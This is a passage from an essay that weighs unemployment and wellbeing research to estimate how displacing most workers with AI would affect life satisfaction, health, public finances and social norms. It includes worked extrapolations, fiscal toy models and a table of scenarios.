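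Chan and colleagues' suggestion about shared joblessness has this problem. It depends mainly on one study, which they describe as British, but they cite *Boon or Bane?*, in which Clark, Knabe and Rätzel analysed German data and found that unemployed men were about equally satisfied wherever they lived. Chan and colleagues don't cite Oesch and Lipps or Roelfs and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from high unemployment, but they do mention in a footnote that job loss raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high.

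Chan and colleagues think a bigger limitation is that nearly all the evidence comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies, whose work ethic and welfare systems may not last. Their evidence also leaves out people who save enough to retire decades early, and poorer countries with long-standing high structural unemployment. They think today's evidence will be most useful in the near term, because the first people AI displaces will still hold today's beliefs about work.

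### Beyond the range of the data

Most studies of shared unemployment come from places where the great majority of people had jobs. The German regional unemployment rates that Oesch and Lipps used averaged 8.6% and never exceeded 22.4%. In the mortality studies that Roelfs and colleagues pooled, the highest national rate was 29.6%. Unemployment in Marienthal was far higher, but people there were also hungry.

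Extending the German results to 80% unemployment shows how little they can tell us about it. For someone in their first year of unemployment, Oesch and Lipps' estimates imply these gaps in life satisfaction compared with people who have jobs:

Men: −0.715 + 0.006 × R

Women: −0.403 − 0.017 × R

*R* is the regional unemployment rate in percent. The 0.006 for men is not statistically significant.

In these formulas, *R* is almost certainly the actual unemployment rate rather than its distance from the average, which researchers often use instead. Oesch and Lipps' simpler model, which leaves out the effect of *R* on the gap, gives an average penalty of 0.660 for men and 0.535 for women. If *R* is the actual rate, the formulas give almost the same penalties at average unemployment, 0.663 and 0.550. If *R* were the distance from the average, they would give 0.715 and 0.403, a much worse match.

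| Regional unemployment | Gap for men | Gap for women | Total loss for a man | Total loss for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (average) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 22.4% (highest observed) | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 80% (extrapolated) | 0.24 | 1.76 | 2.09 | 3.76 |

The last two columns compare having no job at each unemployment rate with having a job when the rate was 8.6%. They include the fall in everyone's satisfaction as unemployment rises, which is 0.026 points for men and 0.028 for women for each percentage point of unemployment.

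By these formulas, the gap for men at 80% unemployment would be about a third of its size at average unemployment, while the gap for women would more than triple. There is no obvious reason why mass joblessness would have such opposite effects on men and women, so the formulas probably become unreliable long before unemployment reaches 80%.

Extrapolating to 80% unemployment also magnifies small uncertainties. The standard error of the men's 0.006 is 0.005, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about −0.004 to 0.016. At 80% unemployment, that range runs from unemployed men being 1.0 points less happy than men with jobs to being half a point happier. Clark and colleagues' coefficients, from the same survey, also imply that unemployed men would be happier, by about 0.3 points.

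The total losses are just as unreliable. If the estimates are taken literally, a man who has a job today would lose 2.1 points by being jobless at 80% unemployment. That is three times what he would lose at average unemployment, even though the gap between employed and unemployed men shrinks by about two thirds.

Extrapolating from these findings in a straight line may be wrong. People might hardly change their view of joblessness while most adults work, then change it quickly once most don't. Data from places with 5% or 20% unemployment would look the same whether people's views would shift at that point or never change at all. The optimists' theory could therefore still be right, but this possibility is not evidence for it.

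### How the total adds up

Even if widespread job loss halved the wellbeing penalty for each jobless person, displacing 80% of adults would do eight times as much total harm as 5% unemployment. With a penalty of 0.7 points today, the average loss across all adults would rise from 0.035 points to 0.28.

This calculation leaves out the harm that unemployment already does to people with jobs. *New measures of the costs of unemployment* uses surveys of 3.3 million Americans to estimate that, for people with jobs, an extra percentage point of local unemployment is about as bad as a 4% cut in household income. Across the whole population, this indirect harm is fifteen times as large as the harm the unemployed suffer from their lower incomes. Worry about job security seems to be an important reason for the indirect harm, but Clark and colleagues found that it explained only about a sixth of the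 effect on German men.

Including this harm narrows the gap between near-universal displacement and today's unemployment, because displacement would leave fewer workers to worry. On Oesch and Lipps' estimate for men, 5% unemployment lowers the wellbeing of each person with a job by about 0.13 points, which raises the average loss across all adults from 0.035 to about 0.16. If the 20% who still had jobs under near-universal displacement also lost 0.13 points each, the average loss would be about 0.31, which is twice today's loss rather than the eight times found when this harm is left out. But 0.13 may be too low for these workers, since they might feel far less secure after watching 80% of adults lose their jobs.

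### What permanence would change

Most people who lose a job today eventually find another. If they couldn't, the harm would last longer, but each year might not be worse than the last. Oesch and Lipps found that, with household income held constant, men's wellbeing penalty was 0.66 points in the first year of unemployment and 0.53 in later years. For women, it was 0.54 and 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance. They call constant income a somewhat unrealistic assumption because benefits usually run out, but it is close to what a basic income would provide. At best, men whose income held up got used to about a fifth of the loss. Because Oesch and Lipps combined all the years after the first, we can't tell from their figures whether people adapt further over decades.

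People also seem to keep wanting work during long unemployment. Oesch and Lipps cite a Swedish study in which 66% of the long-term unemployed said they would work even after a big lottery win, compared with 63% of those unemployed for less time.

An end to *job hunting*, by contrast, would reduce the harm. Chan and colleagues think today's unemployed may be a worst case, because they are looking for work, can't find it and live among people who have it. In the pandemic surveys, the unemployed were less satisfied with their lives than full-time workers, and the gap was about half as large for people who had stopped looking, though some of those people had never wanted a job. But displaced people would get this relief only once governments and families accepted that there were no jobs to find. While some jobs remained, benefit offices would probably still require people to apply for them.

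### How much money could make up for

AI might also make displaced people much richer than today's unemployed. The economist Betsey Stevenson writes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that richer people in every country tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income raises it by about the same amount.

In Oesch and Lipps' data, though, doubling household income adds only about 0.14 points for men. A man would need about 24 times his old household income to make up for a penalty of 0.66 points, or about five times if shared displacement halved the penalty. The true multiples are probably lower, since estimates based on year-to-year changes in reported income tend to understate how much money matters. Even so, a basic income that only replaced his salary would leave most of the loss in place.

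Money may do even less for people's sense of purpose. Stevenson uses a Gallup poll of 132 countries in which people in poor countries were *more* likely than those in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Accounting for religion removes the difference. In Japan, people with higher incomes report slightly more *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, but volunteering and community life are much more strongly associated with it. This doesn't show that volunteering creates a sense of purpose, because people who already have one may be more likely to volunteer.

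Marinescu cites a randomised trial of a guaranteed income as evidence that extra money doesn't necessarily improve wellbeing in the long run. Chan and colleagues leave such trials out of their review because most participants still worked or needed to. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether a secure income would protect someone who could never work again.

### Whether governments could pay

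All of this assumes that displaced people would receive an income, but automation could make it harder for governments to provide one. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European countries that tax labour more heavily than capital. In the model, as machines take over tasks, more income goes to the owners of capital, so tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy.

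In the main scenario for the European Union, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the government deficit rises by nearly 1% of output if public services expand to meet demand. If governments kept services at their old level, the deficit would fall by about 1.5% of output. Everyone in the model still has a job, so these figures leave out the cost of supporting displaced workers.

Bastani and colleagues also find that governments could offset the higher deficit by raising benefits only in line with prices or wages, which would grow more slowly than the economy. People who depended on those benefits would fall further behind the owners of capital, even if they could still buy as much as before.

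Near-universal displacement would shift far more income from labour to capital. In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60 and pay 40% tax, and owners of capital earn 40 and pay 20%. The government collects 32, and workers take home 36. AI then cuts the workers' share of output to 10%.

| | Before | AI, no growth | AI, output triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' take-home pay | 36 | 6 | 18 |
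| Tax revenue | 32 | 22 | 66 |
| Revenue left after paying for the old services | 0 | −10 | 34 |
| Cost of replacing lost take-home pay | 0 | 30 | 18 |

Without growth, the government couldn't even pay for its existing services. If output tripled, the government could pay for those services and replace all lost take-home pay, provided the services cost no more than before. A secure income for everyone would therefore depend on rapid growth, higher taxes on capital or both.

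Politics could be a bigger obstacle to redistribution than funding. The ability to work is widely shared, whereas a small minority own most capital, and ownership of AI is even more concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore predicts that full automation will increase inequality unless governments intervene.

### New roles, and children who never expect a job

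When the need for work fell in the past, societies created respectable ways of not working. Stevenson notes that young people stayed in school longer as American farms needed fewer workers, and that much of the 20th century's reduction in work came in childhood and retirement. Few people think less of a 15-year-old or a 75-year-old for not having a job. Displaced 35-year-olds would need a similarly respectable role, and high school and retirement took decades to become normal.

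The history of housework is a less encouraging precedent. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the need for the skilled work that millions of women did at home. Stevenson argues that many of these women lost their sense of purpose, which the writer Betty Friedan called the "problem that has no name" in 1963. Yet their circumstances were close to the optimists' ideal, since most of their neighbours were in the same position, few people expected them to earn a living, and their husbands' wages kept coming in.

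Their unhappiness has other possible explanations. These women hadn't stopped working, because standards of cleanliness and cooking rose with the technology. American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965. They also faced legal and social barriers to having careers or controlling their own money, so they may have felt trapped more than useless. Many eventually found a new role in paid work, an option that people displaced by AI wouldn't have.

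Whatever replaced the norm to work could also make people unhappy. Marinescu points out that women's life satisfaction has fallen over the past few decades even as their economic position improved, perhaps because new norms required them to succeed both at work and at home. If people without jobs were expected to be brilliant parents, artists or volunteers instead, many would feel they were failing.

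Researchers measure the unemployment penalty by comparing people who lose a job with people who keep one, so it would hardly apply to children who grew up without expecting a job. Researchers would have to compare these children with earlier generations, who would differ from them in many other ways. Even if the children felt no shame about not working, they might lack routine or purpose without knowing that jobs used to provide these.

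The generation just before them could suffer most. Its members would have spent years studying for jobs that disappeared before they could get them. Chan and colleagues warn that unemployment may leave especially deep scars on the young. Young people can also be slow to give up on the kind of job they grew up expecting. In the Gulf states, for example, many have chosen to stay unemployed while waiting for a comfortable government job.

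### A long and uneven transition

Even if near-universal displacement turned out well, people might have to live through decades of uneven displacement first. Stevenson compares this to the early Industrial Revolution in Britain. Between 1760 and 1840, output per person grew while wages barely rose, and a typical person born at the start of that period stopped working before ordinary people saw any benefit.

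The transition could do more harm each year than the final state. Suppose the share of adults without work rises steadily from 5% to 80% over 30 years, and each displaced person loses 0.7 points while most adults still have jobs but only 0.35 once half are out of work.

| Year | Adults displaced, out of 100 | Loss per displaced person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Just before year 18 | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
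| Just after year 18 | 50 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.35 | 28 |

More than half of the harm over the 30 years happens in the first 18 years, when fewer people are displaced but each suffers more. This result depends on the norm weakening late. If the loss per person shrank steadily from the start, the total would climb to about 28 without a peak in the middle. The norm to work declined slowly in American tweets, even after the pandemic layoffs, which makes a late change more plausible.

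The effect on wellbeing would also depend on who lost their jobs first. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs that a planner who wanted to maximise total welfare would phase out work gradually, and only for less productive workers who cared little about their jobs apart from the pay. Those people would probably feel more like voluntary retirees than like today's unemployed.

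Employers, however, choose whom to replace mainly by cost. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the people most at risk are highly paid lawyers, consultants and financiers (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Fortune, 2026). Many of them have built their identities around being good at their work. Cowen adds that losing status hurts people more than gaining it helps them. If he is right, AI could reduce average wellbeing just by changing who has status, even if nobody became unemployed.

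### Economists who expect most people to keep working

Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment, but he thinks AI will change most jobs and that people will find the adjustment painful. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is "reasonably confident" that AI won't cause unemployment that is as bad as in 2009–13 and lasts even longer. He expects a series of disruptions, some rapid, over years and probably decades. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks without eliminating the jobs they belong to. Marinescu thinks AI is unlikely to automate most jobs in the medium run, because machines can't yet do physical work cheaply enough. But she expects many people to move from intellectual to physical jobs, often after long unemployment and for lower pay.

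Wages could rise while workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. If their share falls from 60% to 50% but output grows by half, total pay rises by a quarter. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation should raise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. But in their model, automation stops raising wages once labour's share falls below a certain level, so the estimate offers little reassurance about an economy in which AI does nearly everything.

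Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists what would happen if, by 2030, AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' 80% range as 45.5% to 61%. Even at the bottom of that range, nearly half of adults would still be working or looking for work. The median economist also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

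On average, the economists gave such rapid progress a 14% chance. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so that figure may already be out of date. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Faster progress alone might therefore not persuade many of them that most jobs will disappear.

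Others are more worried. In July 2026, a group including economists and technology leaders warned that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*).

If Cowen, Berger and Marinescu are right, most people would keep their jobs, and the studies of ordinary unemployment would apply fairly directly. That would be better for society as a whole. But those who lost their jobs would get little comfort from others being unemployed too, because they would still live among people who worked, many of whom would expect them to find another job.

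### The likely penalty in different scenarios

How much each displaced person suffers would depend on how many others were displaced and on what happened to their own income. In this table, "today's penalty" is the loss of wellbeing an unemployed person in a rich country typically suffers now.

| Adults displaced | Income | Likely penalty per person | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Ordinary benefits | About the same as today's, perhaps larger for women and people still looking for work | Fairly high, because regional studies cover this range |
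| 10–20% | Full pay, secure for life | Smaller, but still substantial for people who wanted to keep working | Moderate |
| About half | Ordinary benefits, under growing strain | Probably larger, because prospects and finances are worse while the norm to work may survive | Low |
| About half | Full pay, secure for life | Probably smaller, with a lot of envy and uncertainty | Low |
| Nearly everyone | Little, or easily withdrawn | Probably larger | Moderate on the direction, low on the size |
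| Nearly everyone | Full pay, secure for life | Smaller, perhaps by half or more for life ratings | Low |
| Nearly everyone, and most grew up not expecting a job | Full pay, secure for life | Perhaps very small, but hard to define | Very low |

These judgements depend more on income than on how many people are displaced. The evidence that money and security help comes from several kinds of study, including comparisons of safety nets and of furloughed workers on full and partial pay. The evidence that it helps to have many other people out of work too is weaker and often contradictory.

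The estimate of "half or more" for life ratings is partly a guess. Unemployed Germans recovered a little over a third of their lost satisfaction when they retired and nobody expected them to work anymore. People displaced along with nearly everyone else might recover more, because their friends would be free during the day and they would have fewer workers to envy. They might also recover less, since retirees could look back on a finished career.

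Health might improve less than life ratings, since even with generous benefits, deaths rose sharply among Danish and Dutch men in the year after their workplaces closed.
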